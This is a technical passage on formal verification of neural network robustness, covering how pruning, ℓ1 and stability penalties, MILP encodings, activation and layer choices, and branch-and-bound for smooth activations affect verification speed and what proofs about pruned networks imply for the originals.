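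Some of the advantage of neuron pruning may come from lost robustness, since a less robust network has more counterexamples to find. On the smaller network, accuracy under a simple gradient attack was 32% without pruning, 35% with 90% of the weights removed, and 17% with 27 neurons. The study doesn't separate counterexamples from proofs.

### Why an ℓ1 penalty does more than remove weights

The likely explanation for the difference is that an ℓ1 penalty during training also stabilises neurons. A linear classifier shows why, and also why adversarial training has a similar effect. Let the score be f(x) = w·x + b and the label y be 1 or −1, so that the classifier is right when y·f(x) is positive. An attacker may change each input xᵢ by some δᵢ between −ε and ε:

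y·f(x + δ) = y·f(x) + y·Σ wᵢδᵢ.

The attacker does the most damage by setting each δᵢ to −ε·y·sign(wᵢ), which lowers the result by ε·|wᵢ|. The worst case is therefore

y·f(x) − ε·‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose the training loss is max(0, 1 − y·f(x)). Adversarial training then minimises

max(0, 1 − y·f(x) + ε·‖w‖₁).

Whenever the adversarial loss is positive, it contains an ℓ1 penalty with weight ε. The slope of |wᵢ| is the same however small wᵢ gets, so this penalty keeps pushing small weights towards zero, whereas the push from a squared penalty would fade. Xiao and colleagues call adversarial training and training with an explicit ℓ1 penalty equivalent, but they differ once the classifier is right by a wide margin, because the adversarial loss is then zero and its penalty disappears, while the explicit penalty continues to act. In deep networks, the link between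 adversarial training and sparsity is only empirical. Xiao and colleagues saw adversarial training produce many sparse layers, but the first row of their table shows that this wasn't enough for fast verification.

The same sum also determines whether a first-layer neuron is stable. If the neuron's input is z on the original image, it switches at distance |z|/‖w‖₁, as in MMR, so it is unstable exactly when |z| < ε·‖w‖₁. The penalty helps when it removes weights that add to ‖w‖₁ but barely affect z. For example, border pixels in MNIST are almost always black, so their weights have almost no effect on z, but an attacker can still brighten those pixels.

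The effect compounds with depth. If the absolute values of each neuron's incoming weights add up to s, each layer can multiply the width of the ranges by up to s. Reducing s by 10% in each of six layers almost halves the maximum final width. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (Plate, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) notes that interval bounds typically grow exponentially with depth because IBP ignores the dependence between neurons.

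The counts of unstable ReLUs support this explanation. In the 2018 experiment, the ℓ1 penalty reduced the number of unstable ReLUs by two thirds. Removing the small weights afterwards barely changed that number, but it still halved the search time and cut the build time by a factor of four. This second step best isolates the effect of sparser constraints. A twofold speedup would not show up on the unpruned 2020 networks if their queries needed far longer than 600 seconds.

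The last row of the 2020 table supports the same conclusion. ERAN solved every query on the networks trained with a strong penalty on the scale factors, although no weights or neurons had been removed. A neuron whose scale factor is zero has a constant input, so it is stable. In the logs of Gurobi, the commercial MILP solver inside MIPVerify, these networks and the neuron-pruned ones had less than a quarter as many integer variables as the weight-pruned ones.

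Removing the smallest weights after training narrows the bounds much less than you would expect from how many are removed. If the weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, the smallest half make up only 20% of the sum of absolute weights, while the smallest 90% make up 74%. This fits the finding that weight pruning helped most when 90% of the weights were removed, although fine-tuning can make the remaining weights larger.

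The explanation isn't proven, because the two experiments also differed in architecture and robustness training. Neither experiment tested Xiao and colleagues' ℓ1 penalty on the 2020 networks.

The number of weights matters more for an incomplete verifier, which doesn't search through cases. ERAN's incomplete version took 2.12 seconds per query on the unpruned small network, 0.40 seconds with 27 neurons, and 0.23 seconds with 90% of the weights removed.

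### When sparse networks break the solver

Marabou sometimes stopped immediately on these networks and reported that no counterexample existed, and MIPVerify sometimes returned "not a number" instead of an image. *Verification of Neural Networks* counts these failures as timeouts, so the scores in the table may understate how easy the networks are to verify. All of Marabou's failures occurred on networks trained with the penalty on scale factors, which explains its score of zero in the last row.

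MIPVerify's developers traced its failures to Gurobi, which had trouble with badly conditioned matrices, where tiny rounding errors can cause large errors in the solution. The cause may be tiny leftover coefficients next to ordinary ones, since zeros alone don't make a matrix badly conditioned. Setting those coefficients to exactly zero might help, but the study doesn't test this.

Marabou's failures are more worrying than a timeout because a user would take its report that no counterexample exists as proof of robustness.

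### Repeated pruning and a normalised stability loss

Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) pruned networks gradually in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?* They trained a network, removed the smallest 20% of its remaining convolutional weights, reset the others to their initial values, and trained it again. After 16 rounds, about 3% of the weights were left. The share of unstable neurons generally fell as the network became sparser.

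They also combined pruning with a modified RS loss. Their networks use batch normalisation before each ReLU, so reducing the scale factor γ is another way to lower RS loss by mere rescaling. Their normalised version, NRS loss, is

−tanh(1 + u·l/γ²).

Halving both γ and the constant that batch normalisation adds cuts u·l to a quarter, and dividing by γ² cancels the change. Li and colleagues also stop this loss's gradient from reaching γ, so the loss can't interfere with how batch normalisation learns its scale.

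The table shows their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 2/255. The verifier, β-CROWN (the branch-and-bound method at the core of α,β-CROWN), had 300 seconds for each of 200 images. Channel pruning removes whole filters.

| Training and pruning | Kept | Standard accuracy (%) | Verified accuracy (%) | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, unpruned | all | 82.4 | 1.5 | 279 |
| Adversarial, weights | 3% | 62.2 | 23.5 | 135 |
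| Adversarial, weights and RS loss | 3% | 60.2 | 23.5 | 134 |
| Adversarial, weights and NRS loss | 3% | 60.7 | 25.0 | 131 |
| Adversarial, channels | 35% | 56.9 | 26.0 | 73 |
| Certified, unpruned | all | 54.1 | 43.0 | 6.7 |
| Certified, weights | 13% | 61.0 | 50.1 | 6.7 |
| Certified, weights and RS loss | 13% | 58.6 | 46.3 | 6.5 |
| Certified, weights and NRS loss | 21% | 62.2 | 51.2 | 6.1 |
| Certified, channels | 79% | 59.2 | 47.5 | 5.7 |

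With adversarial training, weight pruning raised verified accuracy by 22 points and lowered standard accuracy by 20. Accuracy under attack also fell, from 68.6% to 55.4%. NRS loss added only three images to the result of plain weight pruning. Channel-pruned networks were the fastest to verify but the least accurate.

The tradeoff was much better on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. HYDRA, which chooses the weights to keep by minimising a robustness loss, raised verified accuracy from 2.0% to 41.5%, while standard accuracy fell only from 94.8% to 91.2%.

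With certified training, pruning hardly changed the verification time, but both kinds of accuracy rose, seemingly because the network itself was better. Li and colleagues concede that larger networks in earlier work had achieved much better results. They chose a network that β-CROWN could handle within 24 GB of memory.

These gains are also somewhat overstated. Li and colleagues verified the network from every pruning round and reported the one with the highest verified accuracy, so they used the same 200 images to select the network and to evaluate it. They had no such choice of versions for the unpruned network.

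### Making a finished network sparse

Pruning by size ignores what the weights do together. Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024), in *VNN*, instead solve a linear program for each layer of a trained network, starting with the first. It minimises the sum of the absolute weights and biases under three conditions, which must hold for every image in a validation set:

- Every neuron in this and later layers stays on or off as before.
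- The outputs of this layer stay within a chosen tolerance of their old values.
- The network still predicts the correct label.

Even with zero tolerance, the program can improve the first layer. On MNIST, each first-layer neuron has 784 weights and a bias, but the validation set has only 200 images. Many weight vectors therefore produce the same outputs on all of them, and the program finds one with a small ℓ1 norm. The small norm narrows the neuron's bounds, as shown above. The whole procedure took 40 to 618 seconds for networks with two to eight hidden layers.

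Most of the evaluation used incomplete verifiers. The only test with a complete verifier ran Marabou on a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, allowing 600 seconds per query. There were 1,800 queries, one for each of the nine wrong labels for 200 images. The table of results doesn't include the perturbation radius.

| Original network | Sparse network: proved | Sparse network: counterexample | Sparse network: timeout |
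|---|---|---|---|
| Proved (41) | 41 | 0 | 0 |
| Counterexample (805) | 269 | 275 | 261 |
| Timeout (954) | 927 | 0 | 27 |

Timeouts fell from 954 to 288, and proofs rose from 41 to 1,237. Some of the new proofs reflect greater robustness rather than faster verification. In 269 cases, Marabou proved the sparse network robust where the original network had a counterexample. Some of the 927 proofs in the last row may have the same cause. Even with this method, larger networks remained impractical for Marabou, which timed out on more than 75% of their queries.

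The procedure needs enough validation images for the size of the network. A network with eight layers of 200 neurons had an accuracy of over 90% at a tolerance of 0 or 10%, but its accuracy fell to about 80% at a tolerance of 30%.

Ordinary weight pruning did poorly by comparison. Baninajjar and colleagues tested a publicly available network with seven layers of 200 neurons and nine pruned versions with 10% to 90% of the weights removed. None of the pruned versions was easier to verify than the original.

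### Removing neurons with a penalty on whole neurons

The neuron pruning of 2020 lowered accuracy by three points at its strongest setting. Cacciola, Frangioni and Lodi (2023) lost much less in *Structured Pruning of Neural Networks for Constraints Learning*. They penalise each neuron's incoming weights as a group, using structured perspective regularisation (SPR). Over part of its range, the penalty is proportional to the Euclidean length of the weight vector, so its slope there doesn't decrease as the vector shrinks. This lets it push all of a neuron's weights to zero together, much as an ℓ1 penalty does for single weights. The authors then delete neurons whose weights all fall below a threshold and fine-tune the network for ten epochs.

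Cacciola and colleagues used Gurobi with a 1,800-second limit to check whether MNIST images could be altered so that the network gave them the second most likely label. The distance bound was 5, which makes sense only as a limit on the total change across all pixels, since each pixel ranges from 0 to 1. They trained three networks per layout and ran one query on each. The accuracies below are means.

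| Hidden layers | Neurons after pruning | Accuracy (%) | Time before pruning | Time after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 50 | 72–82 | 97.4 → 97.7 | 8–21 s | 2–4 s |
| 2 × 100 | 141–149 | 97.9 → 98.0 | 35–39 s | 16–18 s |
| 2 × 200 | 199–201 | 98.0 → 98.0 | 782 s, two timeouts | 19–28 s |
| 6 × 100 | 302–357 | 97.7 → 97.4 | 475 s, 818 s, one timeout | 44–231 s |

None of the completed queries had a counterexample, so the speedup doesn't come from networks that are easier to refute. In the third row, halving the number of neurons made the search at least 28 times faster, for reasons that varied with network size. With two layers of 100 neurons, Gurobi explored about 3,000 subproblems both before and after pruning, so the speedup came from subproblems that were faster to solve. With two layers of 200, Gurobi had explored over 400,000 subproblems when it reached the time limit before pruning,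 compared with about 3,000 in total after pruning.

Cacciola and colleagues also argue that weight pruning could slow Gurobi down. Since version 10.0.1, Gurobi can detect a neural network inside a MILP and tighten its bounds, and scattered zeros might prevent that detection. They didn't test this directly.

Later measurements don't support a general preference for removing neurons. In 2026, Lastruccio and colleagues compared weight pruning, neuron pruning by size, and SPR on more than 1,000 networks. They optimised over networks that approximate a test function or a chemical process. This uses the same MILP encoding as a robustness query but covers a much larger input region. Pruning made the solver between ten and ten thousand times faster, with the largest gains on the most complex networks. Weight pruning and SPR gave most of the best combinations of accuracy and speed. Removing the smallest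 weights was enough for small networks, while SPR needed the least pruning to make the problem solvable for the largest ones.

They attribute the speedups to smaller problems, fewer integer variables and tighter bounds. Both weight and neuron pruning tightened the bounds, and deep, narrow networks gained most because the effect compounds across layers.

Weight pruning can compete with neuron pruning because it usually reduces accuracy less. In *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks*, Pham, Ren and colleagues (2025) note that structured pruning, such as removing whole neurons, can remove fewer parameters before the network's performance becomes hard to recover. They use pruning for a different purpose, searching the pruned network for counterexamples that also fool the original.

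## What does a proof about a pruned network say about the original?

A proof covers only the network that the verifier analysed. Pruning changes the network's function, so a property that holds for the pruned network can be false for the original. Take the small example from earlier, but double the weight of the second neuron:

y = 0.1 + ReLU(x + 0.5) − 2·ReLU(x).

For x ≥ 0, the network y = 0.1 + ReLU(x + 0.5) − 2ReLU(x) equals 0.6 − x, so its output is negative above x = 0.6. Deleting the second neuron leaves y = 0.1 + ReLU(x + 0.5), which is never below 0.1. A verifier would correctly prove that the pruned network's output is positive, but the original network would still violate that property.

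The simplest remedy is to deploy the pruned network. The pruning experiments above assume this, since they report the pruned network's accuracy next to its verification time. But someone who has to verify a particular network, perhaps one already in use, can't swap it for another. For them, a result about the pruned network is useful only if they know how much its outputs can differ from the original's.

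### Removing neurons without changing the function

Two networks are locally equivalent on a region if they give the same output for every input in it. Any property of the outputs over that region then holds for both networks or for neither. Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020), in *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, shrink a ReLU network in three ways that preserve local equivalence:

- Delete a neuron that is always off.
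- Merge an always-on neuron into other always-on neurons of its layer, if its incoming weights are a linear combination of theirs.
- Remove a whole layer if all its remaining neurons are always on, by multiplying its weights into those of the next layer.

The merging step works as follows. Suppose neuron i has incoming weights wᵢ = Σ αₖwₖ, where k runs over the other always-on neurons. Its output is then

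hᵢ = Σ αₖ(hₖ − bₖ) + bᵢ,

where h stands for outputs and b for biases. If vᵢ is the weight from neuron i to some neuron in the next layer, the method adds αₖ·vᵢ to each vₖ, adds vᵢ·(bᵢ − Σ αₖbₖ) to the next neuron's bias, and deletes neuron i.

In the earlier example with two always-on neurons, y = 0.1 + ReLU(x + 1.5) − ReLU(x + 1), both incoming weights are 1, so α = 1. Merging the second neuron into the first changes the first neuron's outgoing weight from 1 to 0 and the output bias from 0.1 to 0.6, which leaves the constant y = 0.6.

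Deleting stable neurons makes each of a complete verifier's subproblems smaller but doesn't remove any 0/1 variables. It is more useful to compress the network once over its entire input domain, with every pixel between 0 and 1. The small network is then equivalent to the original on every robustness region inside that domain, so every later proof about the small network also holds for the original.

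Few neurons are stable over such a large domain unless training encourages it. In 2020, Serra and colleagues tried the method on MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Without an ℓ1 penalty, it couldn't remove any neurons. With a light penalty, it removed about 30 of the 200, and accuracy was 98.1%, compared with 98.0% without the penalty. With a penalty five times as strong, it removed about 62, but accuracy fell to 97.1%.

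Finding the stable neurons was the slow part, because it meant solving MILPs for every neuron. *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (Serra, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) replaced these with a single MILP. It searches for an input that puts as many neurons as possible into a state, on or off, not yet observed for them. Each such input rules out some candidates for stability. When the solver proves that no input can rule out any more, all the remaining candidates are stable. Running the training images through the network first removes many candidates with little computation.

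On MNIST, the new method was a median of 83 times faster than the old one. In sufficiently large MNIST networks trained with an ℓ1 penalty that didn't lower accuracy, it removed about 20% of the neurons and 40% of the connections. Most runs on the largest networks still hit the three-hour limit, though these networks had at most a few hundred neurons per layer or five layers. A faster variant skips the MILP and treats a neuron as stable if it never switched between active and inactive on the training images. About 1% of those neurons did switch on test images, so this variant doesn't provide the guarantee.

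### Smaller regions and weaker kinds of equivalence

More neurons are stable in smaller input regions. Lahav and Katz (2021), in *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, measured this on the collision-avoidance networks, which have only five inputs. Over the whole input domain, 4.2% of neurons were stable. They divided the range of each input into eight parts, which gives 32,768 boxes. In the average box, MILP bounds alone showed that 67.3% of neurons were stable.

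In a random sample of 50 boxes, the full procedure removed 82.5% of the neurons on average. This figure includes 12.3% that were not stable but whose removal never changed which label had the highest score. If two networks assign the same label to every input in a region, a proof that the label stays constant there for one network also holds for the other, but a proof about the scores does not.

Checking this weaker equivalence is slow. Each query compares the original network with an edited copy, and Lahav and Katz allowed Marabou up to four hours for each one. They could remove a whole set of such neurons at once in 75% of the boxes they tried. For a single robustness query, proving equivalence could easily take longer than verifying the original network.

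### When the outputs differ by at most τ

Ordinary pruning does change the scores, but a proof can still transfer if the change is small compared with the margin, the gap between the correct label's score and the highest wrong one. Let f be the original network and g the pruned one, and suppose that no score differs by more than τ anywhere in the region. For the correct label c and a wrong label j,

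f_c − f_j = (g_c − g_j) + (f_c − g_c) − (f_j − g_j) ≥ (g_c − g_j) − 2τ.

In the worst case, pruning raises the correct score by τ and lowers the wrong one by τ, which adds 2τ to the margin. So if the pruned network's margin stays above 2τ throughout the region, the original is robust there. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*. They also prove that if the pruned network's margin falls to −2τ or below anywhere in the region, the original is not robust. They want smaller networks because their solvers run on special hardware with room for few binary variables.

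With τ = 0.3, the verifier has to prove that the pruned network's margin is above 0.6 instead of above zero, which holds for fewer images. If the pruned network's smallest margin is 0.8, the original's is at least 0.2, so the original is certified robust. If the pruned network's smallest margin is 0.5, the original's could be anywhere from −0.1 to 1.1, so the original's robustness is undecided even though the pruned network is robust.

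Finding τ is difficult because it has to hold for every input in the region, so bounding it is itself a verification problem. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern et al., 2024) proves that deciding whether two ReLU networks always choose the same label is as hard in the worst case as verifying one network. Earlier work had shown the same for deciding whether their outputs stay within a given distance. Calculating τ exactly would also have to include the neurons of both networks, which could make it slower than verifying the original directly.

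Li, Liu and colleagues avoid an exact calculation by using a formula:

τ ≤ Σₗ ‖ΔWₗ‖ · Hₗ₋₁ · ‖W′ₗ₊₁‖ · … · ‖W′_L‖.

Here ΔWₗ contains the weights removed from layer l, Hₗ₋₁ is an upper bound on the absolute values entering that layer, and W′ denotes the pruned network's weights. The norm ‖·‖ is the largest sum of absolute incoming weights for any neuron in the layer. Each term therefore multiplies the largest error that pruning can introduce in one layer by the most that the later layers can magnify it.

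This bound takes little computation but grows quickly with depth. Suppose the inputs are at most 1, there are no biases, the absolute weights into each neuron add up to 3, and pruning lowers that sum by 0.05. With three layers, each layer contributes 0.45, so the bound on τ is 1.35 and the pruned network needs a margin above 2.7. With six layers, the bound is 72.9 and the margin must exceed 145.8. A smaller perturbation radius doesn't solve the problem, since the two networks' outputs usually differ even on the unperturbed image. Fine-tuning would add to the bound because it changes the weights that pruning left in place.

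Li, Liu and colleagues ran no experiment on this transfer, so we don't know how often the margin exceeds 2τ in practice. A related measurement by Lahav and Katz isn't encouraging. They replaced unstable ReLUs in the collision-avoidance networks with straight lines and added up the possible errors. When they allowed an error of 0.0001 per neuron, the bound on the output error was 0.02. At 0.001 it was 2.64, and at 0.01 it was 525.1. Even the last setting removed only 4.9% of the neurons, including the stable ones. They note that these bounds are far from tight.

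### Tighter bounds on the difference

Differential verifiers analyse two networks together, which bounds the difference between their outputs more tightly than bounding each network separately. Separate bounds ignore that both networks receive the same input. For example, IBP bounds the output of the original small example, y = 0.1 + ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x), between −0.9 and 1.6. Subtracting the separate bounds for two identical copies of this network allows a difference of up to 2.5, although the true difference is zero.

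*ReluDiff* (2020) instead carries the difference forward layer by layer. If h and h′ are the two networks' activations at some layer, the difference between the next weighted sums is

W·h − W′·h′ = W′·(h − h′) + (W − W′)·h,

plus any difference in the biases. Both terms are small when the networks are similar, and both are zero when they are identical. *NeuroDiff* (2020) tightened the treatment of the ReLUs, and Teuber and colleagues made the approach faster with a different way of representing the bounds. On pruned networks that classify particle jets for CERN, their tool was a median of more than 300 times faster than α,β-CROWN at checking equivalence. A bound from such a tool could replace the formula for τ. Their method didn't help to prove that two networks always choose the same label, however, and they argue that this is a limitation of differential verification in general.

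One could also let the bound fail for some inputs. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) bounds the difference between the two networks' outputs for at least a chosen share of the inputs in a region, inserting dummy zero neurons where pruning removed real ones so that the layers line up. This can show that a compressed network usually behaves like the original, but it can't transfer a proof of robustness, because a counterexample may lie among the remaining inputs.

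Parts of a proof about the original network can also be reused to verify the compressed one. *MUC-G4* (2025) takes the sets of contradictory constraints found while verifying the original and tries them on the compressed network. These carried over well when compression only rounded the weights. Pruning changed the neurons' on/off states more, so the remaining search required more computation.

### Using the pruned network to find counterexamples

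A counterexample needs no bound on τ, because anyone can check it by running it through the original network. Pham and colleagues therefore use Gurobi to search for counterexamples with the pruned network's MILP. The objective is to maximize a chosen wrong label's score minus the correct label's. Whenever Gurobi finds a feasible input, they evaluate the original network on it. If the wrong label scores higher there, the input is a counterexample and the search stops, even if the pruned network scores the correct label higher.

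The experiment used 160 problems, each with its own network, split evenly between MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The networks had two or four hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons. The limit on the total change across all pixels varied by problem, from 4.5 to 5.5. Each network had 40 pruned versions, which combined five pruning rates with three choices: whether to prune weights or neurons, whether to remove the smallest or random ones, and whether to fine-tune. Gurobi had a time limit of 300 seconds for each pruned version and for the original.

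The table shows how often the search on the pruned network found a counterexample sooner than a direct search on the original. It covers pruning by size and leaves out the time spent on fine-tuning.

| What they pruned | 30% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, no fine-tuning | 67.5% | 71.3% | 89.4% | 92.5% | 83.8% |
| Weights, fine-tuned | 65.6% | 70.6% | 90.0% | 96.3% | 93.8% |
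| Neurons, no fine-tuning | 75.0% | 78.8% | 70.6% | 72.5% | 65.0% |
| Neurons, fine-tuned | 59.4% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 49.4% | 46.3% |

For weight pruning, the share rises up to a pruning rate of 90% and then falls. Heavier pruning made the successful searches much faster, but more searches ended without a counterexample. Light pruning solved more problems, and on MNIST it led to fewer timeouts than the direct search.

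Fine-tuning often made the pruned network less useful for finding counterexamples. After neuron pruning, it lowered the success rate at every pruning rate. After weight pruning, it helped at the higher rates, but searching the original directly was generally faster once Pham and colleagues counted the time fine-tuning took. Some of the networks without fine-tuning classified images little better than chance and still led to counterexamples. A likely reason is that fine-tuning restores accuracy by moving the remaining weights away from their original values, while the search needs a network that reacts to small changes in the input as the original does.

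These results compare one MILP search with another. They don't include gradient attacks such as PGD, the usual way to look for counterexamples quickly. The networks were also small, and the advantage appeared less often with four layers than with two.

If the search finds nothing, the original may still have a counterexample. In the example at the start of this section, the pruned network's output is positive everywhere, while the original's is negative for every x above 0.6. Gurobi maximises the violation on the pruned network, so it would minimise 0.1 + ReLU(x + 0.5), which is smallest at x ≤ −0.5. It could prove the pruned network safe without ever trying an input above 0.6.

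## Which activations and layers keep an exact encoding small?

Pruning changes a network's weights after its layers have been chosen, but the choice of layers sets the largest number of 0/1 variables that an exact encoding can need. For example, a max-pooling unit can add four, while a strided convolution that shrinks the image by the same factor adds none. Some activation functions, including the sigmoid, have no exact MILP encoding of any size.

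### Counting 0/1 variables

A MILP encodes linear functions directly and needs 0/1 variables only to choose between linear pieces. The table gives the maximum number of 0/1 variables each building block can need and the condition under which it needs none.

| Building block | Function | 0/1 variables at most | None needed if |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, z) | 1 | the range of z doesn't cross 0 |
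| Leaky ReLU | max(z, αz), with 0 < α < 1 | 1 | the range of z doesn't cross 0 |
| Clipped ReLU | min(c, max(0, z)) | 2 | the range of z crosses neither 0 nor c |
| Maxout with two pieces | max(p, q) | 1 | p − q never changes sign |
| Sorting a pair | max(p, q) and min(p, q) | 1 for both outputs | p − q never changes sign |
| Max-pooling over k values | max(x₁, …, x_k) | k | one value's lower bound is at least every other value's upper bound |
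| Convolution, average pooling, residual addition, batch normalisation | linear | 0 | always |

Most of these counts follow from rewriting the function with ReLUs. A leaky ReLU equals αz + (1 − α)·ReLU(z), so it needs the same number of 0/1 variables as a ReLU. A clipped ReLU equals ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − c), which contains two ReLUs. For a sorted pair, the larger value is p + ReLU(q − p) and the smaller is q − ReLU(q − p), so both outputs use the same ReLU. Two ordinary neurons could need two 0/1 variables, so sorting in pairs halves the worst case. Larger groups lose this advantage because sorting four values, for example, takes five pairwise comparisons, and so five variables for four outputs.

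The leaky ReLU's relaxation is slightly tighter than the ReLU's. Its triangle has area −(1 − α)·l·u/2, which is 1% smaller at α = 0.01. A larger α shrinks the triangle further but also makes the network more nearly linear. A drawback is that a leaky ReLU that is always off still passes αz to the next layer, whereas a ReLU that is always off outputs zero and drops out of the problem.

Rewriting every activation as ReLUs can add unnecessary variables. Froese and colleagues note that a ReLU network of the same depth and at most three times the width can represent any two-piece maxout network. For example, max(p, q) can be written as ReLU(p − q) + ReLU(q) − ReLU(−q). The last two terms only pass q through the layer, but both are unstable whenever q can change sign. Encoding the maximum directly needs one variable instead of up to three.

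The relaxation matters as well as the number of variables, and two exact encodings with the same number of variables can have different relaxations. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, give the example of v = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) with both inputs between 0 and 1. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 the true output is 0, but the relaxed big-M encoding allows v = 0.25. Adding the inequality v ≤ 0.5·x₂, which holds for every true output, rules this out. The big-M encoding doesn't include this inequality because it bounds v using only the sum of the inputs, not their individual values. Anderson and colleagues derived such inequalities for ReLUs and for maximums, and adding a few rounds of them made Gurobi faster by orders of magnitude on some MNIST verification problems.

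### Max-pooling and strided convolution

A 2×2 max-pooling unit outputs the largest of four neighbouring values. Tjeng and colleagues encode a maximum y with one 0/1 variable aᵢ for each input xᵢ. Exactly one aᵢ must equal 1, and for every i

- y ≥ xᵢ
- y ≤ xᵢ + (1 − aᵢ)·(Uᵢ − lᵢ),

where lᵢ is the lower bound of xᵢ and Uᵢ is the largest upper bound among the other inputs. If aᵢ = 1, the two constraints force y = xᵢ. If aᵢ = 0, the second constraint has no effect. The unit therefore needs four 0/1 variables, although the fourth is determined by the other three.

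Bounds can reduce this number. Suppose the four inputs lie in [0.6, 0.9], [0.1, 0.7], [0.2, 0.5] and [−0.3, 0.4]. The maximum is at least 0.6, so neither of the last two inputs can be the maximum, and the verifier drops them. If the second input's upper bound were 0.55, the verifier could drop it too, and the unit would copy the first input. The same rule lets a verifier discard wrong labels before the search.

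Like 2×2 max-pooling, a convolution with stride 2 halves the image's height and width, but it evaluates its filters only at every second position in each direction. The convolution is linear, so it needs no 0/1 variables, and each ReLU after it needs at most one. With max-pooling, the network evaluates the filter at four positions, applies a ReLU to each result and takes the maximum, which can need eight 0/1 variables per output. Taking the maximum first and then applying one ReLU gives the same output with at most five, because ReLU never reverses the order of its inputs.

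The small MNIST network that Tjeng and Xiao used has stride 2 in both convolutional layers. Its first layer produces 14 × 14 positions for each of 16 filters, or 3,136 ReLUs. Full-resolution convolution with ReLUs and max-pooling would give the same output size but need up to 25,088 binary variables. Computing bounds would eliminate many of them, but the verifier would need bounds for four times as many neurons. Strided convolution may lose some accuracy, because it skips three quarters of the positions.

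A residual connection adds a layer's input to the output of a later layer. The addition needs no 0/1 variable, but it can loosen interval bounds. If x lies between −1 and 1 and the skipped layers compute −0.5x, the sum is 0.5x and lies between −0.5 and 0.5. IBP treats x and −0.5x as independent, so it adds their intervals and gets −1.5 to 1.5.

### Folding batch normalisation

During training, batch normalisation uses the mean and variance of the current mini-batch, so one image's output depends on the others. After training, these statistics are constants. If z = W·h + b is the output of the preceding linear layer, batch normalisation computes

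γ·(z − μ)/√(v + κ) + β,

where μ and v are the stored mean and variance, γ and β are learned, and κ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. All of this is linear in h. With s = γ/√(v + κ), a single linear layer does the same job if its parameters are

W′ = s·W and b′ = s·(b − μ) + β,

where each neuron has its own s, which multiplies its row of W. For example, take a neuron with weight 2, bias 1, γ = 0.5, v = 4, μ = 3 and β = 0.2, and ignore κ. Then s = 0.25, the new weight is 0.5 and the new bias is −0.3. For h = 4, both versions give 1.7.

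*Verification of Neural Networks* uses these formulas to fold batch normalisation layers into the network because some verifiers don't accept them. The folding comes after training and neuron pruning, which both need the separate layer. Layer normalisation, common in transformers, can't be folded this way because it divides by a standard deviation computed from the current input.

### Why smooth functions have no exact encoding

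A MILP can encode a piecewise-linear function exactly, but not a curved one. Once all its 0/1 variables are fixed, only linear constraints remain, and the inputs and outputs that satisfy them form a shape with flat sides. A finite number of 0/1 variables gives a finite number of these shapes, which can't reproduce a curve. This rules out sigmoid, tanh and GELU, the smooth activation used in many transformers, as well as softmax, which divides exponentials by their sum. Attention would be curved even without its softmax, because it multiplies pairs of quantities that both depend on the input. A softmax at the end of a classifier is harmless because it doesn't change which score is highest, so the verifier can leave it out.

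One option is to approximate the sigmoid with straight segments. If each segment joins two points on the curve whose inputs are h apart, the error is at most about 0.012·h². Eight segments between −4 and 4 keep the error below 0.013, and making that bound a hundred times smaller takes 80 segments. Every segment adds choices to the MILP, and later layers can magnify the error. As with pruning, a proof about the approximation also doesn't automatically apply to the original network. Training and deploying the piecewise-linear version avoids this problem, because the verified network is then the one in use.

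The other option is to keep the curve and split its input range. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) added this to α,β-CROWN as GenBaB. The verifier picks a neuron with bounds (l, u) and a point p between them, then creates subproblems for [l, p] and [p, u]. In each, it encloses the curve between two new straight lines. One split at zero makes a ReLU linear in both subproblems, but splitting a sigmoid only brings the lines closer to the curve.

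The best p isn't always the midpoint. For each type of nonlinearity, GenBaB computes in advance the p that leaves the smallest total area between the lines, and stores the results in a lookup table. This takes one to two minutes per model for ordinary activations and about 12 minutes for a vision transformer.

Shi and colleagues tested networks trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1/255, with 300 seconds per image. They removed images that a simple bound had proved robust and images on which a PGD attack succeeded, then kept up to 100 of the rest. The table shows how many of these α,β-CROWN proved robust without branching and with GenBaB.

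| Activation | 4 layers of 100 neurons | 4 layers of 500 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 28 → 58 | 16 → 24 |
| Sine | 4 → 60 | 4 → 22 |
| GELU | 44 → 82 | 27 → 39 |

Branching helps with every activation, but less in wider networks. The rows can't be used to rank the activations, because Shi and colleagues filtered the images separately for each network.

Branching also helped verify small vision transformers that contain both ReLUs and attention. For one with a single layer and three attention heads, it raised the number of proofs from 1 to 49, out of at most 67. Branching on only the ReLUs gave 47, so most of the benefit came from the network's piecewise-linear part, even though its attention is what prevents an exact MILP encoding.

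### What "complete" means for a smooth network

Suppose a verifier has to prove that x² + m is never negative for x between 0 and 1. It splits the interval into boxes and, in each box, replaces x² with its tangent at the midpoint. For a box from 0 to w, this gives a lower bound of m − w²/4. If m = 0.01, the bound is positive whenever w is below 0.2, so the verifier finishes the proof after halving the box next to zero three times. If m = 0, the property is still true, but the bound is negative for every w and the search never ends. Splitting the input therefore settles properties that hold or fail by some margin, but can run forever on those that hold with no margin.

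Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, note that exact verification of tanh networks leads to questions whose decidability depends on contested hypotheses. They therefore study δ-robust verification, in which the verifier must answer "yes" if some output comes within a tolerance δ of the forbidden set and "no" if every output stays more than 2δ away. In between, either answer is acceptable. A "yes" therefore doesn't always mean that a counterexample exists. With δ = 0.01, a network whose closest output is 0.005 from the forbidden set is safe but still gets a "yes".

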